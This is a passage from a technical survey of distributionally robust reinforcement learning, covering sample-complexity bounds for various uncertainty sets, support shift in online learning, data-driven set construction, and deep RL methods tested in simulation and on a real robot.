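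| KL, medium radius | Wang and colleagues | at most $(2/p_{\min}+H\sqrt\rho)\,SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $\rho\le1$ |
| KL, large radius | Wang and colleagues | $SA/p_{\min}$ | $\rho\ge\ln(1/p_{\min})$ |

With total variation, learning takes fewer samples as the radius $\rho$ grows. Nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\rho$ at every step, so one state's advantage over another lasts at most about $1/\rho$ steps. The values of different states are therefore close together, which leaves less noise to average out. Robust learning in this sense never needs more samples than ordinary learning.

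Unlike total variation sets, KL sets can amplify an error in the estimated centre, because they can contain models in which a rare event is several times more likely. In a KL ball of radius 0.1 around the machine's nominal model, the probability of a breakdown can rise from 0.02 to 0.109. If the learner estimates 0.01 instead of 0.02, it computes a worst case of 0.081. The error of 0.01 in the estimate becomes 0.028 in the worst case, whereas with a total variation ball it would stay at 0.01. With 50 samples, there is also a 36% chance that the learner sees no breakdown, and then the estimated KL ball contains no model in which the machine breaks, whatever the radius.

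Wang and colleagues show that this sensitivity disappears at small radii, where KL-robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to constants and logarithms. By contrast, Panaganti and Kalathil's KL bound grows without limit as the radius shrinks, even though the problem approaches ordinary learning. But the small-radius range can be narrow. For the machine it ends at 0.01, while the owner's decision changes only at a KL radius of 0.044, so the guarantee of no extra samples covers only radii too small to affect the policy.

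At a radius of $\ln(1/p_{\min})$ or more, nature can put all the probability on the worst next state that can occur. The agent then faces a "worst-path" problem, in which it maximises the lowest possible return. For the machine, this happens at a radius of 3.9. Running fast is then worth 1, because the machine breaks at the first step. The learner only has to find out which transitions can happen, not how probable they are, so the number of samples doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. If the breakdown probability is 0.02, 228 samples include at least one breakdown with 99% probability.

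Between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds do not always match. Wang and colleagues prove, however, that at a constant radius, such as 1, any algorithm needs about $H$ times as many samples as ordinary learning, so the KL problem itself accounts for some of the extra samples.

### When training never reaches the states that matter

A generative model lets the learner study any situation it likes. In an ordinary training run, the agent starts each episode from a given state and sees only the states that its own actions lead to. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, study robust learning under this restriction. The agent plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each in the nominal environment, with policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. They measure its performance by its regret, the total shortfall in robust value:

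$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\mathcal U}(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}_{\mathcal U}(s_1)\Big].$$

This sum excludes the rewards the agent collects during training. A policy can do well in every training episode and still add to the regret, because its robust value depends on models the agent never trains on. If the regret grows only as $\sqrt K$, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero, and a policy picked at random from the $K$ episodes is eventually close to the best robust one.

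Lu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this in general. Their example has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. The agent starts in the good state and, in the nominal environment, never leaves it. But a total variation ball of radius $\rho$ also contains models that move the agent to the bad state with probability $\rho$. One of two actions in the bad state gives a better chance of returning, but the agent never visits that state in training, so it can't learn which action is better.

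For example, with three steps per episode, a radius of 0.1, and nominal chances of returning of 0.9 and 0.5, the wrong action lowers the robust value by $0.1\times0.4=0.04$. Because the agent can only guess, it loses 0.02 per episode on average in at least one of the two possible environments, however many episodes it plays. With a generative model, the learner could identify the better action by trying both in the bad state a few dozen times.

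Lu and colleagues call this difficulty "support shift", meaning that the worst model visits states outside the range, or "support", of the training data. Those states need not be unreachable in the nominal environment. If it leads to the bad state with probability $2^{-H}$, the agent needs exponentially many episodes to see it.

Earlier work avoided the problem or overlooked it. Wang and Zou assumed that the learner already had a policy that explores the environment well. Dong and colleagues assumed that every transition has positive probability in training, and claimed a regret of order $\sqrt K$ for total variation sets. Lu and colleagues report that the proof misuses a lemma and that the bound is invalid.

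### An assumption that removes the difficulty

Learning becomes possible again if some state has an optimal robust value of zero, a condition that Lu and colleagues call vanishing minimal value. The machine example satisfies this condition, because a broken machine earns nothing whatever its owner does. Nature moves whatever probability it can to such a state, where the agent does not need to know how to behave. The two-state example fails the condition because the agent can escape from the bad state, which therefore has a positive value.

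Under this condition, the worst case over the total variation ball equals $1-\rho$ times the worst case over a different set, which contains the models where no probability exceeds $1/(1-\rho)$ times its nominal value. Any next state with zero probability under the nominal model therefore has zero probability under these models too. In the previous section's example, three next states had values 10, 6 and 0 and probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and a ball of radius 0.1 gave a worst case of 4. In the new set, the worst-case model raises the last two probabilities to 0.556 and 0.333, which leaves 0.111 for the first. The average value is then 4.44, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 4 again.

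Lu and colleagues build an algorithm on this result. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from all the data so far and uses them to compute robust values, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It then plays the policy with the highest values. The bonus encourages exploration and shrinks as an action is tried more often. The algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value in about $\min(H,1/\rho)\,H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. This rate has the same form as the one Shi and coauthors obtain when any state and action can be sampled at will.

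The condition holds in tasks with an irreversible failure. Lu and colleagues apply it to inventory control, where the model includes an emergency state that the system never leaves. The condition fails in tasks where the agent can recover from anything, and in those tasks the training data may not contain the best way to recover.

### ORVIT and the limits of smoother sets

Another way around support shift is to choose a set that can't produce it. Chi-square balls, like KL balls, contain no model that visits states the nominal model rules out. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *ORVIT*, develop an online algorithm for these sets, again by adding a bonus to estimated robust values. Its only listed input is the radius. An earlier version of the paper, *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (2025), states these bounds on the number of samples, again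 without logarithms:

| Set | Enough for the algorithm | Needed by any algorithm in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | $H^5(1+\rho)SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^5(1+\rho)SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| KL | $H^5e^{2H^2}SA/(p_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$ | $H^5SA/(p_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$ |

Here $p_{\min}$ covers only transitions that occur under the optimal robust policy. Ghosh and colleagues describe both results as near-optimal, though the KL result only "up to the dependency on H". That dependency includes a factor of $e^{2H^2}$, which is about $10^{87}$ for ten-step episodes.

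They also maintain that the results need no additional assumptions, because rarely visited states cause no trouble in these sets. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) contradicts this. It measures exploration difficulty with the "supremal visitation ratio", which compares how often states are visited under models in the set with how often they are visited in training. Its lower bounds show that the amount of data needed for online robust learning must depend on this ratio, and that learning can be exponentially hard when the ratio is unbounded.

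An example supports the second view. An agent walks down a corridor of 60 cells. In each cell, a fair coin determines whether it moves on or leaves through a side exit, which gives a reward of 1. At the far end are two doors, one with a reward of 1 and the other with none. During training, the agent reaches the doors about once in $10^{18}$ episodes. But a chi-square ball of radius 1 around a fair coin contains a coin that always sends the agent onwards, so the robust value is 1 for a policy that picks the right door and 0 for one that picks the wrong door.

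Each extra cell in the corridor doubles the number of episodes the agent needs to learn anything about the doors. The chi-square upper bound grows only as about the sixth power of the corridor's length, so it can't hold in general without some limit on how rarely training visits the states that matter. The KL bound is consistent with the example only because of its exponential factor. Smoother sets exclude states that training can never reach, but states that it almost never reaches are still a problem.

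### The radius remains an input

In all these results, more data brings the learner closer to the best robust policy for the radius it is given. None of the theorems proves that the set covers a real target, and Clavier and colleagues assume that it does.

Panaganti and Kalathil briefly show one way to choose the radius. In a grid world where the agent crosses a frozen lake, they computed policies for radii from 0.1 to 1.6 and played 1,000 games with them under several levels of random disturbance. The policy computed for a radius of 1.2 won most often. Some of these radii exceed 1, the maximum total variation distance under their definition, so their code presumably uses the $\ell_1$ distance, which is twice as large. They ran the games in the altered test environment, so this method requires access to the target or a good imitation of it.

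## Learning the set from experience

In the methods described so far, data determine only the centre of the set, and the designer fixes its radius. Other methods also use experience to determine how large the set should be, or which states and actions need one.

### Detecting adversarial transitions

Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe their work as the first attempt at learning in a robust MDP. In their setting, nature controls some state-action pairs. Each time the agent uses such a pair, nature can pick any next-state distribution from a set $\mathcal U_{s,a}$, and its pick can depend on everything that has happened so far. All other pairs are stochastic, each with one fixed distribution. The agent doesn't know which pairs nature controls, and it sees the next state but not the distribution that produced it.

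If nature controls only a few pairs, an agent that plans for the worst case everywhere gives up reward unnecessarily. But an agent that treats every pair as stochastic can also do badly. In an example from the paper, action 1 always earns 0.18 per step. Action 2 leads to a junction, and from there the agent goes either to a good region that earns 0.25 or to a second junction. The second junction leads either to another region that earns 0.25 or to a bad one that earns 0.01. Action 3 leads straight to the second junction.

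Suppose nature behaves well while the agent spends equal time on actions 2 and 3, then sends the agent to the bad region whenever it takes action 2. After an equally long second period, the agent has seen the first junction lead to the second junction half the time, and the second junction lead to the bad region half the time. It multiplies these frequencies and concludes that action 2 ends badly a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 0.19. In fact, action 2 has ended badly half the time, because nature turned both junctions bad at once. The agent keeps choosing action 2 because 0.19 is more than 0.18, but it earns only 0.01 per step.

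The algorithm of Lim and colleagues avoids this with a list of adversarial pairs, which is empty at first.

1. Compute a policy. For pairs on the list, assume the worst distribution in $\mathcal U_{s,a}$. For all others, use the observed frequencies and add a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate.
2. Follow the policy, and after each step test whether the pair just used has led to much worse outcomes than predicted.
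3. If a pair fails the test, add it to the list permanently and return to step 1. Also return to step 1 whenever the number of visits to some pair has doubled.

The test compares predictions with outcomes. At the $j$-th visit to a pair, let $v_j$ be the average value of the next state that the current model predicts, and let $V_j(s'_j)$ be the value of the state that actually followed. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $\tau$ steps taken so far in total, a pair fails after $n$ visits if

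$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[v_j-V_j(s'_j)\big]>5H\sqrt{nS\ln\frac{4SAH\tau^2}{\delta}}.$$

Chance alone makes the sum on the left grow roughly as $\sqrt n$, so a stochastic pair almost never fails the test. If outcomes keep falling short of the predictions by a fixed amount, the sum grows in proportion to $n$ and eventually crosses the threshold. Outcomes that look non-random but are as good as predicted don't make a pair fail, because the agent loses nothing from them.

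In the reviews of *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* published by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, a referee asked whether nature could behave well long enough to escape detection and then cause unlimited losses. The referee accepted the authors' reply that the threshold grows only as $\sqrt n$ while the shortfall can grow as $n$. Detection can still be slow. With five states, three actions, ten-step episodes, $\delta=0.05$ and a million steps so far, a pair that falls short by 1 point per visit fails the test only after about 463,000 visits.

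### The regret theorem and its benchmark

Lim and colleagues compare the agent with a planner who knows which pairs are adversarial and knows the true probabilities of all the others. This planner follows the policy with the best worst-case value, $V^*$. Over $K$ episodes, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's regret satisfies

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^*-\text{reward collected in episode }k\big]\le\tilde O\big(SH^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}\big),$$

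where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The bound has the same form as that of UCRL2, a standard algorithm for environments without any adversarial pairs, so the uncertainty about which pairs are adversarial does not change the rate.

Unlike the regret of Lu and colleagues, this sum counts the rewards that the agent actually collects. It can be negative because the benchmark planner always plans for the worst case, while the agent benefits whenever nature is not adversarial. In the paper's one experiment, a version of the example above, the algorithm collected more reward than this planner, and UCRL2 collected less. The benchmark is weaker than the best fixed policy in hindsight, but when nature can change the transitions arbitrarily, no algorithm is guaranteed to catch up with that policy.

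A second version of the algorithm, for tasks without episodes, requires that the agent can get from any state to any other no matter what nature does, which excludes tasks where a machine can break permanently.

The learner starts with $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ for every pair, so it learns which pairs need protection but not how much they need. Once a pair is on the list, the agent guards against the whole of $\mathcal U_{s,a}$, even if nature only ever uses a small part of it. This doesn't count as a loss in the theorem, since a larger set lowers the benchmark too. One referee called the setting contrived, and another doubted that a learner could know the sets precisely at the start. The authors replied that learning without this knowledge was one of their "ultimate goals".

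The 2013 paper ends by mentioning preliminary results on learning the right set from a nested family, in which each candidate contains the one before it, and reports very similar regret bounds for this case. Lim, Xu and Mannor (2016) claim in the abstract of the journal version of *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm adapts its level of protection "without knowing the true uncertainty model". Learning from a nested family would be a real step towards handling an unknown radius, since balls of increasing size around one centre form such a family. But someone still has to supply the family, and the largest candidate has to be large enough.

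### Computing a radius from a batch of data

If the environment is fixed and the only problem is a lack of data, statistics can supply the radius. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, consider a learner that has a fixed batch of recorded transitions and can't collect more. The usual set is an $\ell_1$ ball around the observed frequencies. For a pair with $n_{s,a}$ observations, its radius is

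$$\psi_{s,a}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{s,a}}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, balls of this size contain the true distributions for all state-action pairs at once. The factor $2^S$ comes from bounding the error on every subset of next states, and it makes the sets large. With 100 states, 4 actions and 95% confidence, a radius of 0.1 requires about 15,700 observations of each pair.

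Petrik and Russell also build sets from Bayesian statistics. The designer chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over transition models, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. The set is centred on the average model under the posterior. Its radius is the smallest that leaves out less than $\delta/(SA)$ of the posterior probability for each state-action pair. To find this radius, the algorithm draws many models from the posterior, sorts them by their distance from the centre and takes the smallest radius that includes enough of them.

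The difference can change a decision. Suppose the machine's owner has records of 150 fast steps on identical machines, 3 of which ended in a breakdown. The table compares sets at 95% confidence, using a prior under which every breakdown probability is equally likely. Careful running is still worth 6.

| Set | Highest breakdown probability | Robust value of fast running | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
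| Observed frequency only | 0.020 | 8.47 | Fast |
| $\ell_1$ confidence ball | 0.159 | 4.12 | Careful |
| Bayesian set | 0.063 | 6.38 | Fast |

With the $\ell_1$ ball, the owner would need about 990 observations at the same breakdown rate before the robust policy ran the machine fast.

The 95% confidence level means something different in each guarantee. The $\ell_1$ guarantee holds for any true model, and 95% is how often a random batch of data produces a valid set. The Bayesian guarantee takes the data as given, and 95% is a posterior probability, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the prior. An owner whose prior gives high breakdown rates almost no probability gets a small set whether or not that belief is justified.

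### Why a valid guarantee does not require coverage

Coverage is enough to make the robust value a valid lower bound, but Petrik and Russell show that it isn't necessary.

Take the earlier example of three next states, with values 10, 6 and 0, true probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and an average of 5. A set that contains only the distribution (0, 0.8, 0.2) does not cover the truth. But its average is 4.8, so a planner that uses it underestimates the true value, as a lower bound should. If the same holds at every state for the policy's action there, the errors add up in the same direction, and the policy's robust value is below its true value. Formally, it is enough that

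$$\min_{q\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\hat v(s')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}P^*(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat v(s')$$

for the true model $P^*$ and the robust value function $\hat v$ of the policy that the planner will use. A confidence region ensures this inequality for every conceivable value function simultaneously, and hence for every policy. Most of that protection is wasted on policies that nobody will run.

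The learner doesn't know $P^*$, but it can use the posterior to compute a number $g$ that the right-hand side exceeds with probability $1-\delta/(SA)$. The set then only needs to include one distribution whose average value is at most $g$.

The set and $\hat v$ depend on each other, so the algorithm RSVF searches for them by trial and error. It starts with a guessed value function, builds the smallest ball that is safe for it, and solves the robust problem. If the ball is also safe for the resulting value function, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds that function to a list, builds a ball that is safe for the whole list, and solves the problem again. The loop is not guaranteed to end, so Petrik and Russell suggest returning to the ordinary Bayesian sets when it doesn't.

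They first tested the methods on a single transition to five states with known values, aiming for 95% confidence. The $\ell_1$ and Bayesian sets never overestimated the true value in 200 simulated datasets, so they were more cautious than required. RSVF overestimated it 5% of the time, as intended. In two complete decision problems, one of them about controlling a species' population, RSVF gave the tightest bounds of the methods with a guarantee, but it never overestimated the true value, so it was still too cautious.

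RSVF's smaller set comes with a guarantee only for the policy RSVF returns, whereas a confidence region still gives a valid bound if the user later switches to any other policy.

### Sets that change during learning

In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) keep a separate interval for each unknown transition probability and update it as new data come in. The user can stop at any moment and receive a robust policy for the current intervals, along with its worst-case performance. The learner has to know in advance which transitions are possible.

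Each interval has a strength $m$, which is the number of observations it counts for. If a transition occurs $k$ times in $N$ new trials, each end $b$ of its interval moves to

$$b'=\frac{m\,b+k}{m+N}.$$

The strength is itself a range, such as 5 to 10. The update uses the higher value when the new frequencies fall inside the current intervals, and the lower value when the frequencies conflict with those intervals. In a conflict, the old interval counts for less, and the new one can lie partly or wholly outside it.

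If the interval starts at nearly 0 to 1 with a strength of 5 to 10, the 150 fast steps with 3 breakdowns narrow it to 0.019 to 0.081. If the machines then age and the next 50 steps include 10 breakdowns, the interval rises only to 0.063 to 0.110, because its strength has grown to at least 155. Suilen and colleagues cap the strength for environments that change. With a cap of 20 to 30, the same data give 0.148 to 0.166. If the true probability is now 0.2, neither interval contains it, so these intervals can follow a change without covering the new model. Suilen and colleagues also offer intervals with a statistical guarantee, but that guarantee assumes that the probabilities never change.

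In experiments on six problems, the flexible intervals were the first to find an optimal policy every time. In one test, the agent had to get through a chain of 30 states, and the experimenters later swapped the success probabilities of the actions. Of the methods compared, only the flexible intervals reached an optimal policy both before and after the swap. They adapted faster with a lower cap.

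Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, update only the centre. They place an $\ell_1$ ball around the posterior average and move it as data arrive, but they keep the radius fixed, because optimising it again after every change would take too much computation. Their main contribution is a way to explore. The robust value of an action depends on a limited sample, so it has a posterior variance, and they derive an upper bound $w$ on this variance that satisfies its own Bellman equation:

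$$w(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\mathbb E[\hat p(s'\mid s,a)]\,w(s',a').$$

Here $\hat p$ is the worst-case model, and $\nu$ measures how uncertain the agent is about the action itself. In practice $\nu$ is a constant divided by the number of times the agent has tried the action. Derman and colleagues call this the uncertainty robust Bellman equation, or URBE.

The second term passes uncertainty back from later states. Suppose the constant is 1 and the discount is 0.9. If an action that the agent has tried 100 times leads to a final choice that it has tried only 4 times, then $w=0.01+0.81\times0.25=0.21$, almost all of it from the later step. The agent adds random noise with variance $w$ to each robust value and takes the action with the highest total, so it experiments more when it is unsure of those values.

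For larger problems, DQN-URBE uses one neural network to estimate both the robust values and $w$. This version keeps the entire uncertainty set fixed. In one experiment, a simulated Mars rover had to cross a grid, and each move towards the goal had some probability of ending the trip in failure. This probability was 0.005 in training, and the uncertainty set contained 15 probabilities drawn from between 0 and 1. A standard robust agent never reached the goal, even at 0.005. DQN-URBE did, and it also performed better at higher failure probabilities than an agent that explored in the same way without robustness.

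Both robust agents used the same kind of fixed set, so this improvement can't come from a better set. If the 15 draws were uniform, the largest was probably above 0.9, in which case staying away from the goal was the correct robust policy. DQN-URBE most likely did better because its exploration bonus pulled it away from that policy. A user may want that, but no theorem establishes how much protection remains. Derman and colleagues acknowledge that the neural network version violates several assumptions behind their equation and call it a heuristic.

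In another test, the agents balanced a pole on a cart, and the experimenters lengthened the pole from 0.75 to 1.25 during training. DQN-URBE recovered its earlier performance, while the standard robust agent did not.

### Eliminating candidates from a list

The hospital with three models of its patients has an easier problem, because it knows that one of the models is right. In Sun and colleagues' algorithm, each episode passes through $H$ layers of states, and each layer has its own list of candidate models, or prototypes. Before each episode, the algorithm finds the most frequently tried state-action pair in each layer and discards the prototypes that fit that pair's data badly. It then follows the best robust policy for the remaining prototypes, which include the true model with high probability.

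A test on one pair is informative about the rest of the layer only if the prototypes differ everywhere to a similar degree. Sun and colleagues assume that a prototype's error at any other pair is at most $\kappa$ times its error at the tested pair. Over $K$ episodes, their regret against the best policy for the true model is then at most

$$H^2\kappa\sqrt{4KSA\ln(3HK/\delta)}.$$

The proof in the appendix has an extra factor that depends on the number of states and is missing from the theorem, but in both versions the regret grows only as $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors.

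They prove the same bound for a simpler algorithm that always uses the prototype closest to the data, so robustness doesn't improve the rate. On a small grid with four or ten prototypes, though, the robust version earned more reward in the first episodes, and with randomly generated prototypes its performance fluctuated less. An ordinary learning algorithm that didn't use the prototypes eventually caught up and, with ten random prototypes, was slightly ahead after 2,000 episodes.

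The list also provides a stopping rule. If every wrong prototype differs from the true model by at least $h$ at every pair, only the true one remains after on the order of $S^2A/h^2$ episodes, up to logarithms. (The theorem has $h$ in place of $h^2$, but the proof requires the square.) The learner doesn't have to know $h$, since it can see when only one candidate remains.

The rule is unsafe if the list is incomplete. Suppose the owner of the machine considers breakdown probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20, and the truth is 0.09. The owner rejects 0.20 first because it is further from 0.09. If the owner stops there, they run the machine fast, expecting to earn 8.47, but earn 5.52, less than the 6 from careful running. With more data, the owner would have rejected 0.02 as well and discovered that the list was wrong.

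### Variation that the data do not contain

Confidence balls, Bayesian sets and lists of prototypes all assume a single true model, so more data from one factory doesn't protect the owner in another. After 100,000 fast steps with 2% breakdowns, even the $\ell_1$ ball is small enough for the robust policy to run the machine fast. In a more humid factory, where the breakdown probability is 0.12, that policy earns 4.81 instead of 6.

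Even data from both factories would not help if the owner pooled them. With equal numbers of observations from each, the average breakdown probability is 0.07, and with enough data the set shrinks around that figure and excludes both 0.02 and 0.12. Running fast is worth 6.13 at 0.07, so the robust policy runs every machine fast, including those in the humid factory. To learn how much factories differ, the owner would have to estimate each one separately and then assume that the next factory resembles those in the sample.

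The algorithms of Lim and colleagues and of Suilen and colleagues can respond to a change only after it has affected the results. This is acceptable for an agent that keeps learning and can tolerate some losses. The theorem of Lim and colleagues guarantees that the losses stay small compared with the length of the run, but not that the policy at any given moment would do well if nature became adversarial. In their example, an agent that stopped learning during the good period and kept action 2 would earn 0.01 per step from then on, while action 1 would have earned 0.18.

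Transfer from a simulator usually means stopping in this way. A simulator with fixed settings is stochastic by construction, so with high probability every pair passes the test of Lim and colleagues. The list of adversarial pairs stays empty, and the learner approaches the optimal policy for the simulator, however different the real robot is. Varying the simulator's friction during training would change the result, but the designer would then have determined the uncertainty set by choosing the range of friction.

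## Deep reinforcement learning without a set fixed in advance

The learners in the previous section mostly keep a separate estimate for each state and action. That is impossible for a walking robot, whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead, typically one that chooses actions and one that estimates values. The robot's designer also rarely knows which physical properties will differ in the target, or by how much. Some methods therefore generate an uncertainty set during training, some leave it implicit in the training procedure, and some train a single policy to work with many sets.

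### Stretching the set along sensitive directions

Zhang and colleagues describe an environment by a list of parameters $w$, such as masses and friction coefficients, with nominal values $\bar w$. The simplest set is a ball of radius $\alpha$ around $\bar w$. They argue that a fixed ball may not suit every kind of change, so they generate a new set for each transition in the training data:

1. Sample a next state $s'$ from the nominal model.
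2. Estimate its value $V(s')$ with the value network.
3. Differentiate this value by each parameter, which gives the sensitivities $g_i=\partial V(s')/\partial w_i$.
4. Divide by their overall length, so that $d_i=g_i/\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$.
5. Stretch the set in proportion to these numbers:

$$\Omega=\Big\{\bar w+\alpha\tilde w:\ \sum_i\big(\tilde w_i/d_i\big)^2\le 1\Big\}.$$

The learner then lowers its value estimate by a penalty for the worst change within the set, similar to the penalties used for total variation balls in small environments.

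In Zhang and colleagues' example, a particle at position (4, 3) moves straight towards a target. Two friction parameters, both nominally 1, scale its horizontal and vertical movement. The parameters' normalised sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the set is the ellipse $\tilde w_1^2/0.64+\tilde w_2^2/0.36\le1$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the horizontal parameter can range from 0.92 to 1.08 and the vertical one from 0.94 to 1.06.

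The ellipse extends the range of the more sensitive parameter, as Zhang and colleagues say, but only relative to the other parameter. A ball with $\alpha=0.1$ would let both range from 0.9 to 1.1, and the ellipse always fits inside that ball because no $d_i$ can exceed 1. With 100 equally sensitive parameters, every $d_i$ is 0.1, so the generated set is a ball a tenth as wide. The same $\alpha$ therefore gives less protection in a generated set than in a fixed one.

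The figures of 0.8 and 0.6 also don't follow from the five steps if the parameters are the two frictions. The steps then give 0.87 and 0.49, because friction matters more in the direction in which the particle pushes harder. The published figures are the sensitivities to the particle's next position. The version in the experiments also uses sensitivity to the next state, because the agent doesn't know the physical parameters. This version places a bell-shaped distribution around each observed next state and treats its centre as the parameter, so it guards against errors in where the robot ends up, as a stand-in for changes in mass or friction.

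The five steps determine only the set's shape, so the designer still has to choose its size, $\alpha$. Zhang and colleagues raise $\alpha$ until performance in the training environment drops, a rule that uses no information about the target. On their simulated tasks, this gave values from 0.00001 to 0.0005.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on six simulated tasks, which involve a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. They trained every policy with nominal parameters, then varied four physical parameters one at a time, such as the length of the pole or the friction of the ground. To score a policy, they introduced a measure called Robust-AUC:

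$$\text{Robust-AUC}=\frac{1}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}\int_{v_{\min}}^{v_{\max}}R(v)\,dv.$$

Here $R(v)$ is the 10th percentile of the returns when the parameter has value $v$, estimated from 100 episodes at each of 20 values. The maximum score is 1000.

The table compares Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, with and without the generated set that Zhang and colleagues added to it. Scores are averages over the four parameters. Ranks are out of six methods, which also include fixed sets and simple penalties on the value network's weights.

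| Task | SAC alone | SAC with generated set | Average rank of generated set | Best average rank of any other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance pole | 894 | 892 | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| Swing pole up | 367 | 403 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Walker, stand | 664 | 647 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Walker, walk | 516 | 533 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 581 | 732 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 387 | 459 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

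Zhang and colleagues report that their generated set had the best average rank on every task, but their figures support this for only four of the six. On the walker's walking task, a penalty on the network's weights, which uses no uncertainty set, ranked higher. On the running task, the generated set tied with two other methods. The clearest gain was in four-legged walking, where the score under changed ground friction rose from 684 to 970.

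Robust-AUC averages over the parameter's range, so a policy that fails completely at one end can still score well, even though its robust value would be low. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the set's shape, because $\alpha$ differed too. It was five times larger for the generated set than for the fixed ball on two tasks, and ten times smaller on another.

When all four parameters changed together, the generated set scored highest on all three tasks, by 4 to 14 points. When the parameters drifted at random during an episode of four-legged walking, a weight penalty did best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that less cautious policies do better in this test because drifting parameters rarely reach extreme values.

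They also transferred policies from a simulator to a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, and ran 50 trials for each. The policy trained with the generated set stood up about as well as in simulation, while the one trained with SAC alone failed to stand. When walking, the SAC policy hardly moved the robot's legs. The policy trained with the generated set bent and moved all four, but performed much worse than in simulation. Domain randomisation, which trains on many randomly drawn simulator settings, worked better for walking. It needs a simulator with adjustable settings, whereas the generated set needs only one training environment but makes each value update take about one and a half times as long.

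### Sets of false sensor readings

Zhang and colleagues make a set widest where the value is most sensitive, so that training covers the most damaging changes. A designer who wants to limit the damage should make it narrowest there. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) do this in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* for observation errors, where the agent acts on a false sensor reading while the environment continues from the true state. Earlier studies usually let every reading be wrong by up to the same amount, $\epsilon$.

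A uniform limit treats very different errors as equal. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper that earned about 3,550 per episode. Adding 0.4 to the reading of its torso angle did no harm, while adding 0.4 to the reading of how fast the torso was turning cut the return to 415. They therefore ask for the largest set of false readings that keeps the loss of discounted return within a tolerance $\beta$. After several approximations, the permitted error in reading $i$ in state $s$ is

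$$r_i(s)=\frac{\kappa-|g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}.$$

Here $g_i$ measures how quickly performance changes with the reading, and $M_i$ bounds how quickly that rate changes. The constant $\kappa$ is chosen using sampled trajectories so that the estimated loss equals $\beta$.

Suppose two readings have $M=1$ and sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.3 in every state. With a discount of 0.99 and a tolerance of 20, $\kappa$ is 0.5, so the first reading may be off by 0.4 and the second by 0.2.

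Chen and colleagues tested this on 48 combinations of environment, training algorithm and tolerance, using four attacks that chose harmful readings from the set. The largest measured loss stayed within the tolerance in 77% of cases. A better attack might find larger losses, so the true share could be lower. In one failure, the tolerance was 40 and the loss was 128. But the tolerance predicted the damage much better than $\epsilon$ did. With $\epsilon=0.2$ on a simulated running robot, the largest loss was 12 for one training algorithm and 399 for another.

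A policy's undiscounted return can fall a lot even when its discounted return falls only a little, because discounting gives little weight to late rewards. With a tolerance of 40, the strongest attack on one of the hopper policies cut its undiscounted return from 3,228 to 924.

The designer now chooses an acceptable loss instead of a distance. A loss is easier to interpret, but choosing one doesn't establish that real sensor errors stay inside the set. The designer still has to calibrate a penalty within $M$ for each environment and algorithm. So far Chen and colleagues have used these sets only to evaluate finished policies, and they don't know how training against the sets would work.

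### An adversary whose powers define the set

An older approach specifies no set of models. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), treat a modelling error as an extra force. Higher friction, for example, pushes against the direction of motion wherever the robot touches the ground. They train a second agent, the adversary, to apply such forces. Its reward is the negative of the first agent's, so it learns to apply them where they do the most harm.

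The first agent improves for a number of rounds while the adversary's policy stays fixed, then the adversary improves while the first agent's policy stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. If the adversary never changed, the first agent could learn tricks that work only against that adversary.

The designer determines the uncertainty set by choosing where the adversary can push and how hard. For example, the adversary can push the hopper's foot in two directions, and it can push both feet of the two-legged walker. Each adversary policy turns the simulator into a slightly different environment, and the set contains all of these environments. Because the adversary's force depends only on the state, not on the agent's action, the set is s-rectangular.

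It is hard to tell whether such a set covers a particular target. A push on the foot can imitate extra friction, up to the force limit, but generally not a heavier torso. Pinto and colleagues nevertheless found that their policies performed better than ordinary ones when the hopper's torso mass or the ground friction changed. These results are encouraging, but performance on targets outside the set is not guaranteed.

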